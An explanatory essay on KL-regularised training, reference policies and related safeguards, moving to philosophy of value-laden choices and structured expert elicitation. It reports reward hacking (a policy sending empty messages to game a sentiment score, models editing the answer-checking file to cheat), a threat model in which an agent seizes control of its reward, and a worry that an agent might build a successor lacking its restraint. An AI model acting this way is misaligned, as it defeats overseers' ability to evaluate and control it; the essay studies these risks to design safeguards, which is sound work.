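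The policy incurs this KL penalty only once, however long it goes on optimising, and incurs none while it imitates the person and waits for a suitable event. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events that would otherwise be unprecedented, and new ones keep occurring. An agent's ten-billionth step, for example, is unprecedented but takes very few symbols to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

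How much this matters depends on Δ. If the extra code took 5,000 bits, the bound would be about 3,500 nats, and a budget of 20 nats for a conversation could easily rule the policy out. But the same bound spread over ten million tokens is only 0.0003 nats per token. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the theorem is more worrying for a long-running agent with a small penalty per token than for a chatbot giving one answer.

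The argument separately assumes that high reward leads to disaster. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward only by taking control of the reward from its overseers. If the best-scoring policy were harmless, a weak constraint would do no damage.

### The teacher who stopped talking

No real system performs Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a language model. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, which had learned only to predict text, wrote the student's side of a conversation. They trained a policy to write the teacher's side, with the same Mixtral model as its reference. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

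A fixed penalty per token either became negligible once the policy found a high-reward strategy or stopped the policy from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode into the network. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of those four because its policy had gained much less reward.

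With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and further empty messages added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction but could not produce empty messages as reliably.

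GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the less optimised policy won, with 95% margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

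Doubling the episode length without raising the budget halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence, because a low average per token can hide one decisive early change.

The experiment provides less direct evidence that the imitator differs from the people it imitates. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour nearly certain if the reference produces it once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of 22,000 real conversations, and infer that the trained policy is further from the people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not measure the policy's distance from the people. Also, nobody selected the people who wrote Mixtral's training text for their conduct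 as teachers. Some of the damage could have occurred even with a perfect imitator, because the reward was poor and 20 nats is a large budget.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly validate the theorem. In the theory, the harmful policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward, whereas silence is simple for a different reason. They regard Mixtral and their training process as too weak to show the full failure, but think the experiment confirms that an optimiser can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty.

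### A pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes as a remedy an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. The imitator learns from the demonstrator while acting in a world that never resets. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.

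Suppose three equally plausible models of the coin give heads a probability of 0, 0.005 and 0.01. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and gets 0.005. The pessimistic imitator gives heads 0 and tails 0.99. The remaining 0.01 is the probability that it asks the person to choose.

If the true model of the person is among those kept, the pessimistic probability of an action can never exceed the person's own. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

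KL(π, pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π, person)

A policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the pessimistic imitator therefore also stays within that budget relative to the person, and it gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

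The guarantee requires the true model to be in the collection from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. The developer also has to choose α without knowing w. A smaller α makes the guarantee more secure but keeps more models, which leads to more disagreement and therefore more questions.

Requests for help become rarer over time. The sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, though the proven upper bound on this sum can be enormous. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible models of the person, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. With the same settings and equal prior weights, the theorem gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10^50. The simulation is much more encouraging than the theorem, but its models included the true one by design.

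A policy trained against the pessimistic imitator needs the same option to stop and ask, because in some situations every action may be too improbable under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea on a language model because nobody had a tractable way to approximate it. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic, since the ensemble might omit a plausible account of what the person would do.

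### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser is an older way to limit how far an optimiser can exploit a trusted distribution. It ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains that the expected harm from using a quantiliser is therefore at most 1/q times that from using the trusted distribution directly.

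A trusted adviser might be equally likely to recommend any of 1,000 investment plans. One would lose £1 million through a flaw that the utility function misses, and the others would lose nothing. In the worst case, the flawed plan scores highest on the utility function.

| Method | Chance of the flawed plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the adviser's plans | 0.1% | £1,000 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1% | £10,000 |
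| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 10% | £100,000 |
| Choose the highest score | 100% | £1,000,000 |

The quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the adviser's distribution. A KL budget of the same size offers much weaker protection, because an optimiser could use it to raise the chance of the flawed plan to about 43%. The budget limits an average of log ratios, so the optimiser can use most of it on one plan, whereas quantilisation limits the ratio for every plan.

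That limit also makes quantilisation less sensitive to an imitator's mistakes. If the adviser would never recommend the flawed plan, and the 0.1% is a modelling error, the quantiliser with q = 0.1 still chooses the plan at most 1% of the time. But the bound on expected loss holds only relative to the model of the adviser, because the adviser's own expected loss would be zero, and any multiple of that is still zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, raises the same issue in discussing where trusted distributions come from.

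The protection also weakens over repeated decisions. If a harmful scheme takes three steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the trusted distribution, the whole scheme has a probability of one in a billion. Quantilising each step with q = 0.1 can raise this to one in a million, and the multiplier grows tenfold with each further step. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

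*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilization's guarantee holds. The guarantee assumes that demonstrators do acceptably well on average in ways the reward doesn't measure, and that these unmeasured factors can improve an outcome by at most a fixed amount. Without that limit, large unmeasured benefits in some demonstrations could offset serious harm in others, and selecting for the measured reward might keep only the harmful ones.

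Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks modified to have misleading rewards. The quantilisers achieved better true performance than reward maximisers in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, which involves controlling a one-legged robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers learned from a limited set of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theory.

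### Replies and later work

An obvious objection is that restricting a system to what trusted people might do also rules out much of what makes a capable system useful. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong argued that people can often judge results even when they could not have produced the steps. Someone might reasonably reward a system for curing malaria even if it did things no person would have tried. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related objection to limiting how strongly a system optimises, and expects the loss of performance to be too large for the safety gained.

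This objection is strong for research, where the goal is often to find unfamiliar methods. It is weaker for actions such as changing access controls, where a developer may gladly give up some performance to avoid surprises.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reference trained on demonstrations preserves the demonstrators' behaviour. They used arithmetic puzzles that a model could appear to solve by editing the file that checked its answers. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations and then trained with reinforcement learning cheated more than 96% of the time at β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01. They also trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. Multiplying the reward by the discriminator's estimate of how likely an output was to be a demonstration reduced cheating to 1%.

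The result is weaker evidence about the KL penalty than the gap suggests. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating. If the reference cheated equally often, a policy that always cheated would diverge from it by 2.3 nats, a penalty of only 0.023 units of reward at β = 0.01. A correct-looking answer earned 1, so even a reference that imitated these demonstrations perfectly could not have prevented cheating with a penalty that small.

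Their story-writing experiment is closer to imitating people, because the demonstrations were human stories. About 10% of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of those the policy wrote after ordinary reinforcement learning. Even with the strongest KL penalty they tried, the stories were less like human ones than with the discriminator. A discriminator does better here because it compares the policy's writing with what people wrote, so it can penalise a habit to which the imitator assigns too much probability.

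Several proposals keep a real mentor available. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can perform well even where some mistakes are permanent, if it can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. The fraction of decisions on which it asks for help falls toward zero over time.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) turns the open-mindedness that caused the problem in the 2024 theorem into a safeguard. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but thinks they could fall to −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from novelty and much to lose, because it cannot rule out that a permanent loss will follow when something new happens. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent's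 own optimising policy never triggers a given simple event before a mentor has done so.

Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the L required, and the proven upper bound on the expected number of these handovers grows in proportion to L. The agent also can't be computed exactly, and it avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint.

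*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure that developers can run now if they have several models. It draws a response from one of the models at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the response, divided by the average over all the models. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. In the coin example with s = 1, it would never return heads, because one model gives heads zero probability. In this respect it resembles the pessimistic imitator, but it works only if the models do not all share the same mistake.

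### Asking what people would refuse to do

Anyone who builds a reference from people's judgments faces the same difficulty as the imitator. A small probability can reflect either what people occasionally do or the developers' uncertainty about what they do. Suppose a helpline's reference gives a probability of 0.5% to telling a caller with chest pain to wait until morning. Experienced nurses may give this advice to one such caller in 200, when the details justify it. Or perhaps no nurse ever would, but the developers had seen only 198 calls and sensibly allowed for what they had not seen. The probability is the same in both cases, and an optimiser can make the advice routine with a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the reference.

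More careful estimation does not remove the problem, because the cautious estimate may be exactly right as a prediction. Rounding small probabilities down to zero would make the reference policy overconfident and could rule out the rare case in which waiting is correct. Developers need to ask separately what the nurses would refuse to do, and record the answer apart from the probabilities. They can then exclude any action the nurses would firmly refuse to take, whatever the reward.

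Nurses cannot list in advance everything they would refuse to do, and the theorem is about situations that nobody foresaw. The developers therefore also need to record the limits of the nurses' experience, so that in those situations the system can refer the decision to a person instead of treating a guess as permission.

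## Whether these choices depend on values

Nurses who would never give a certain piece of advice are judging how bad its consequences would be, as well as how likely. A developer might still hope to settle the rest of the reference policy, and the KL strength β, by evidence alone. The case against this hope runs as follows:

1. With the same preference data, a different reference policy or a different β produces a model that behaves differently.
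2. Evidence and measured performance do not single out one reference policy and one β.
3. The differences matter to people, and the errors harm some people more than others.
4. So nobody can justify a particular choice without a judgment about which outcomes matter and how much.

The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues and the formula for the target policy support premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 hold only in some cases.

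Philosophers have debated a similar argument about scientific hypotheses since the middle of the twentieth century. Applying the argument to reference policies extends it, and some parts of the debate apply there better than others.

### Inductive risk

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) is the classic statement of the argument that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

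Rudner meant this to apply even to an ideal scientist with no personal biases. It also applies to the significance levels statisticians use to decide whether a result counts. The usual levels were 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that "there is nothing sacred about these three values". Many developers similarly adopted β = 0.1 by following an earlier recipe.

Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, derives a threshold from the costs and benefits. Let L be how much worse it is to accept a false hypothesis than to reject it, and G how much better it is to accept a true hypothesis than to miss it. Accepting is the better option when the probability that the hypothesis is true exceeds

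t = L / (L + G)

If L and G are equal, the threshold is 50%. If L is 99 times G, it is 99%.

The KL strength can have a similar effect. When the reference policy makes response B k times as probable as response A, a share k^β / (1 + k^β) of raters must prefer A for the trained policy to make the two equally likely. If we treat that share as the probability that A is better, this is the right threshold for someone who thinks a mistaken switch to A is k^β times as bad as a missed improvement. For k = 9, a mistaken switch would be 9 times as bad at β = 1, 3 times as bad at β = 0.5 and about 1.25 times as bad at β = 0.1.

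This comparison is an inference from the two formulas, and the raters' share is at best a rough guide to the probability. But the comparison is troubling because k measures how rare a response was, not how much damage it could do. A single β therefore implies the same ratio of losses for an unusual spelling as for unusual medical advice, if their reference odds are the same.

According to Douglas's *Values in Science* (2016), C. West Churchman had made a similar argument in 1948. Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists should apply uniform standards of inference and ignore the wider social consequences of their conclusions. His reply helped establish the value-free ideal, which holds that social and ethical values may influence what scientists study and which methods are ethically acceptable, but not what they infer from the evidence. Scientists could still rely on epistemic values such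 as accuracy, scope and simplicity, which supposedly make a theory a better guide to the truth.

In 2000, Douglas revived the argument and extended it to choices made throughout a study. Suppose researchers testing whether a chemical causes cancer can't tell if some tumours are malignant. If they think it would be worse to miss a carcinogen than to restrict a safe chemical, they could justifiably count the unclear cases as malignant. *Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg, 2017) lists Douglas's conditions for letting values influence a choice of method. It must be quite uncertain which option is most accurate, the options must risk different errors, and some of those errors must be foreseeably worse than others. A developer's choice of β for a medical helpline could easily meet all three.

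### Leaving the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so no single verdict can serve both the veterinarian and the physician. If a scientist instead tells them the probability that the batch contains no active virus, each can weigh it against the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

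Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability must accept the hypothesis that the probability is right, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Another difficulty was that the view does not seem to match ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, notes that philosophers usually credit Jeffrey with the view that scientists can just report probabilities. Jeffrey's main claim, however, was that accepting hypotheses is not scientists' job, and he suggested reporting probabilities only because that seemed to follow.

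Daniel Steel objected in 2015 that real people often lack the precise probabilities that Jeffrey's proposal needs. As Parker and Winsberg explain his objection, scientists have to decide how to represent their uncertainty, for instance with a uniform or a normal distribution. Like any other choice of method, that decision can lead to errors with harmful social consequences.

Parker and Winsberg identify another way that values influence probabilities. Scientists studying a complex system cannot calculate with everything they know, so they use a simplified model in place of some of that knowledge. The simplifications they accept depend on which results they most want to get right. If they had cared more about other results, they would have built a different model from the same knowledge and arrived at different probabilities.

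Correcting for this is rarely possible because large models grow in layers over many years, and later parts may compensate for errors in earlier ones. Asking experts for their own probabilities does not avoid the problem, because their experience with particular models influences what they think.

Dressel defends a limited version of the value-free ideal. Dressel argues that a perfect scientist, who knows all the available evidence and puts the advancement of science first, can always choose to ignore social consequences, so inductive risk does not make value judgments unavoidable. But if two options have equal expected scientific benefits, this scientist should choose the one with better social consequences.

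A scientist could also break the tie at random. *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* (Ward, 2025) discusses this "randomizer reply", according to which scientists could in principle avoid every value-laden choice by flipping a coin. Dressel answers that a coin flip risks losing a social benefit that scientists could have secured without any loss to science. Ties are more common than one might expect, because scientists often know a probability only as a range, such as 0.3 to 0.4.

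Dressel thinks scientists should normally take the scientifically better option when there is one. They may choose another if its social benefit is much larger than the scientific loss, but they should then present the decision as an ethical one. Published guidelines, not individual researchers, should determine how much weight social benefits get.

Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, report that most philosophers in the field now consider the value-free ideal untenable, though several have recently tried to revive it. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025), for example, argue in *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible. They see no reason to think that social values can settle a question that evidence cannot, and add that disagreements about social values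 are harder to resolve. They also distinguish the evidence needed to accept a scientific claim from the evidence needed to act on it.

Katie Steele strengthens Rudner's side in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), arguing that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgments. Advisers often have to report in fixed categories. If no category quite matches what a scientist believes, choosing one means deciding which misunderstanding would be worse.

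### From reports to deployed policies

Jeffrey's reply depends on someone else making the decision, but a deployed model gives its answer directly to the user. In one of Jeffrey's own examples, someone betting that the ice on a lake will hold can offer odds that match their confidence, but a skater cannot arrange to fall only part of the way in. A developer who releases a helpline model is in the skater's position, because each caller acts on the advice they receive. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc's defence does not cover this case either, because it concerns scientific inference and releasing a model is a practical decision.

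Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful before release. In the simple model of β given earlier, w measures how far the reward can be trusted, and β₀ is the KL strength a developer would choose if the reward were exact. Researchers can estimate and report w, and the makers of the helpline and the fiction tool can each choose their own β₀. Using one β for both tools would repeat the mistake of giving the physician and the veterinarian a single verdict.

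The reference policy is much harder to divide in this way, because the same low probability for a response could reflect either a belief that it is usually the worse answer or a judgment that it would do great harm when wrong. A developer who inherits the reference policy therefore cannot keep the belief and replace the judgment unless someone recorded them separately.

Steel's objection applies more strongly to reference policies than to scientific reports. A toxicologist may have at least a rough degree of belief that a chemical causes cancer, but few developers have a settled view on how often a model should support, oppose or stay neutral on immigration. Every reference policy nonetheless assigns exact probabilities to these responses. Parker and Winsberg's argument also applies. Developers collect fine-tuning examples for the tasks they most want the model to do well, and those examples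 also affect its behaviour on subjects they hardly considered.

Sterkenburg points out that there can be good epistemic reasons for choosing a prior. A chemist who expects every sample of a salt to form the same type of crystal relies on a belief about how crystals form. There are similar grounds for using a pretrained model to predict what people write, but not for using it as a standard for what the model should say.

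The usual worry about values in science is wishful thinking, which matters less here. Parker and Winsberg argue that the influence they describe does not particularly encourage it. For example, a German weather agency that prioritises accurate rainfall forecasts for Germany does not make its models more likely to predict rain in Hamburg. The priorities behind a reference policy, however, can directly favour a particular answer, since fine-tuning on supportive responses makes such responses more probable. A preference built into the policy need not be a mistake, because a policy for answering questions is not a claim about the world. Wishful thinking would still be a fault in estimating w, for example if a developer overrated the reward model because a small β gave more impressive results.

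Elliott and Richards note that inductive risk becomes less important as uncertainty falls. Arguments based on the aims of research still apply when uncertainty is low. A climate model built to predict global temperature may be worse at predicting local rainfall, and someone has to decide which matters more, however good the data are. Choosing β can require the same kind of decision, since it may trade correctness against variety even when a program checks every answer.

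### What benchmarks can settle

Many developers would dispute premise 2. They train models with several values of β, test them on held-out examples and keep the value that scores best. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, halving β from its best value sharply lowered Mistral's score, which looks like a clear reason to keep that value.

The score is a good reason to choose a setting if it measures everything the developer wants. Dressel argues that once people have defined a goal well enough, working out which option serves it best requires no further value judgment. Premise 2 may be false for a model that only solves arithmetic problems that a program can check. One setting may let the model solve more of them at the same cost, which would leave little reason to choose another.

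Most models are meant to do more than their benchmarks measure. Suppose two settings of β produce these results for a medical helpline. The figures are invented.

| Result per 1,000 calls | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 1 |
| Callers sent to hospital unnecessarily | 60 | 100 |
| Calls handled correctly | 93.5% | 89.9% |

A benchmark that measures accuracy favours Model A, because it counts every error equally. Model B is better if missing an emergency is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Testing on more calls would make the counts more precise but would not determine what the ratio should be.

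The developers could build a ratio of 20 to 1 into the benchmark, and ordinary tuning would then select Model B, but they would have made the value judgment when they designed the test. Karaca (2021) similarly argues that assessing the risk of error in light of the intended users' social values is an integral part of building and evaluating models that sort cases into categories.

Benchmark scores can also be nearly tied, as they were for the nursing notes and for Mistral's two best settings. By Dressel's reasoning, developers should then ask which setting does more good in ways the benchmark does not measure.

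A more general argument supports premise 2. Johnson (2024) argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that data never fully determine what a learning program should conclude, and that values enter through the program's internal design as well as its data and uses. Dotan (2018) bases a similar argument in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

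Sterkenburg thinks some of these arguments reach their conclusion too quickly. If evidence cannot ultimately justify an assumption, neither can social values, so the lack of a justification does not by itself show that values must provide one. But Sterkenburg accepts that values enter once people turn an abstract method into a working system. This seems right for β as well. Two settings with the same score might produce models that differ only in ways nobody cares about, so premise 2 proves little without premise 3.

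### When only the wording changes

If two reference policies lead to models that give the same advice, but one model writes more smoothly, hardly anyone has an interest in the clumsier one. When a larger β led to long stretches of nonsense in the satellite-imagery experiments, the developers chose the smaller β without having to weigh one group's interests against another's.

Preferring sense to nonsense is technically a value judgment, but an uncontroversial one. Dressel makes the same point about the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who had to be confident that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Judging that such an accident would be terrible imposed nothing on anyone, because nobody could have wanted it, whereas people could disagree about whether to build the bomb at all. Where a choice affects only wording and everyone would prefer the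 same result, Premise 3 fails and the argument gives no reason to look beyond ordinary measures of quality.

Developers should be careful before putting a choice in this category. A reference policy could be fluent in English and poor in Welsh, and the difference would barely affect an average over mostly English prompts. Parker and Winsberg describe a similar problem with weather forecasts. Some African countries might have to rely on global forecasts from North American and Western European agencies that don't prioritize accurate rainfall predictions for Africa. People in those African countries would be less prepared for floods and droughts, even though nobody intended to harm them.

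Length can matter in the same way. The longer answers that often come with a small β may slightly annoy someone reading at a desk, but they could be dangerous for a caller who needs to know whether to phone an ambulance. A developer who wants to test premise 3 should therefore compare candidate models separately for different users and different kinds of error. If the models differ only in phrasing that none of these users mind, the developer can use the benchmark to choose between them.

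### Three senses of "value-laden"

People who disagree about whether a choice is value-laden sometimes mean different things. Elliott and Richards summarise a distinction that Ward drew in 2021: values can motivate a choice, justify it, cause it or be affected by it. For reference policies, it helps to combine motives and justifications, which leaves three senses:

- A choice is caused by values if what someone cared about led to it.
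- It is consequential for values if it affects things people care about.
- It expresses values if a judgment about outcomes is one of the developer's reasons for it, or a reason they would need in order to justify it.

Nearly every choice in machine learning is value-laden in the first two senses. Sterkenburg considers this trivially true, because real projects begin with someone's interests and end by affecting people. The stronger claim in the four-step argument is that developers need a judgment about outcomes to justify their choice.

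Suppose a company distils a large model into a small one to save money and uses the small model as its reference policy. The large model sometimes gave answers opposed to immigration, but the small one almost never does. Nobody at the company thought about immigration when choosing the small model.

Values caused the choice, since the company cared about cost. The choice also has consequences for values, because users will seldom see the minority view and preference training is unlikely to bring it back. But the company had no opinion about how much room that view deserved, so it did not act out of hostility to it.

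It is harder to say whether the company can justify its choice without forming an opinion. Dressel distinguishes between ignoring a consequence and intending it. A funding agency may ignore the effect of a rejection on an applicant's career, but it may not reject someone to damage that career. The company could say it only ignored the effect on minority views. This defence is weaker than the agency's, because applicants' careers are outside the agency's job of deciding which projects deserve money, while the effect on minority views bears on the company's job of giving users good answers.

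Douglas offers a more suitable standard. Everyone has a responsibility not to act recklessly or negligently, including scientists when they make claims that others will rely on. A company that had no reason to expect distillation to remove rare answers might not be to blame for the loss. But a company that knows of the risk, for instance from the work of Cha and Cho, and keeps the small model anyway needs to judge that the saving is worth the possible loss. This is a judgment about outcomes, as the argument's conclusion requires, and it could well be correct, since a cheaper model might reach people who could not afford the larger one.

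The company may not realise that it has a judgement to make. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, argues that using machine learning can commit scientists to subtle methodological choices with far-reaching consequences. Ratti proposes two conditions for keeping control of a scientific tool: what the tool does should meet standards the field accepts, and someone should be able to trace how it produces its results. If these conditions also apply to reference policies, a company that has never examined its small model's stances on immigration meets neither condition on that topic.

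Publishing the details afterwards would help only a little. In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, Nyrup (2022) identifies three ways values enter machine learning: problem formulation, inductive risk, and specification gaming, where a system meets its stated objective but defeats its purpose. Nyrup argues that disclosing values after the fact works well only for problem formulation. Dressel similarly doubts that outsiders can work out how a study would have turned out with a different model. Users who learn that the company distilled its reference policy would know that some rare answers may be missing, but not which ones. The company could find out by comparing the two models' answers before preference training, when it can still change the reference policy easily.

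## Asking people for a reference policy and a KL strength

Comparing a candidate reference policy with another model can reveal which answers the candidate has lost, but someone still has to judge how common those answers should be. Developers could decide this themselves or ask a few specialists. A more careful option is structured elicitation, a documented procedure from statistics for turning people's judgements into probabilities while limiting known biases such as overconfidence. Analysts have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels and how long patients will survive after a new cancer treatment.

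Elicitation matters most when later data will not correct a poor prior. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants to estimate the probability that its new security system will fail. The company will get data only if someone breaches the system, and it will then probably change the system. A reference policy has a similar problem, because more preference comparisons do not reduce the policy's influence on the optimum.

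### How an elicitation works

*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) describes a team with four roles. The decision-maker needs the answer, the analyst designs the elicitation and processes the replies, the facilitator runs the sessions, and at least one expert in the subject helps to word the questions but does not answer them. One person can fill several roles, but the analyst and facilitator should ideally have no stake in the decision. A separate group of experts, usually four to ten, makes the judgements. Research has found no correlation between people's credentials and how well they judge uncertain facts, so Hanea and colleagues recommend recruiting a varied group.

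O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a one-day workshop held in 2014 for a British government project on future demand for health care. Five experts had to judge how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The work went as follows:

1. The organisers collected the relevant evidence in a dossier. The experts spent the morning reviewing it, learning how to make the judgements and practising on another question.
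2. After agreeing on an exact definition of the quantity, each expert privately wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values. They then gave a median, which the true value was equally likely to fall above or below, and quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.
3. The facilitator showed everyone's answers and asked the experts to explain their differences.
4. The group agreed on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" might hold after hearing the discussion.
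5. Software fitted a distribution to these probabilities. The experts rejected the first one because it was symmetrical. They accepted the second even though it ruled out any fall of more than 2%, which they thought unlikely enough to ignore.

The imaginary observer lets people with different opinions produce one distribution without pretending to agree. In O'Hagan's experience, groups have always managed to say what this observer would think.

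The written record lets outsiders judge the result. In this case, the group put the probability of an increase of more than 4% at 20%, although all but one of the experts had privately put it at 25% or more. The facilitator had questioned this and heard their reasons, but nobody wrote them down. O'Hagan concedes that a reader would rightly wonder whether the figure was defensible. Many organisations record much less. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to the body that assesses treatments for Britain's health service. Expert opinion informed 23 of them, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method.

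### Four protocols

The 2014 workshop followed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of templates and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. They updated the software in April 2026. Three other protocols are in common use.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How the group reaches one distribution |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Open discussion led by a facilitator | Experts agree on an impartial observer's view |
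| Cooke's classical model | None required | Average that gives more weight to experts with better test scores |
| Delphi | Anonymous feedback between rounds | Average of the final answers |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Average, with or without weights |

In Cooke's model, experts answer the questions of interest and also calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. In one American study of food poisoning, for example, experts answered a calibration question about how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Experts usually give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

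The analyst then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing results at least as bad as the expert's if the stated ranges were right. For example, if seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about nine in a million. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

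In Delphi, experts work separately and revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. Soares and colleagues note that consensus has no settled definition, and that researchers have accepted anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by averaging the experts' distributions after a fixed number of rounds. The Authority's first attempt failed because the experts had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions. IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a fuller discussion among the experts and can use Cooke's calibration questions.

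### How well the protocols perform

Experts' stated ranges are often wrong. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered calibration questions from their own fields. About three-quarters failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, meaning that someone with accurate ranges would score that badly less than one time in twenty.

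Cooke and colleagues weighted the experts by their scores, setting the weights with about 80% of each study's calibration questions and testing them on the rest. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted combination had a better overall score than one that treated all experts equally. The gain came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Perfectly accurate ranges would average 0.5.

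These differences between experts were not just luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts whose scores could differ only by chance. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if chance explained the scores.

They also found that asking for ranges improves single estimates. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave 1.46 times the error of combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times the error of doing the same with unequal weights. On the salmonella question, the true answer was 200. The average of 48 medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

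All this evidence comes from calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that researchers rarely observe the quantities they want to know, since otherwise they would not have needed experts. The case for Cooke's model therefore depends on extrapolating from questions with known answers to similar questions whose answers are unknown.

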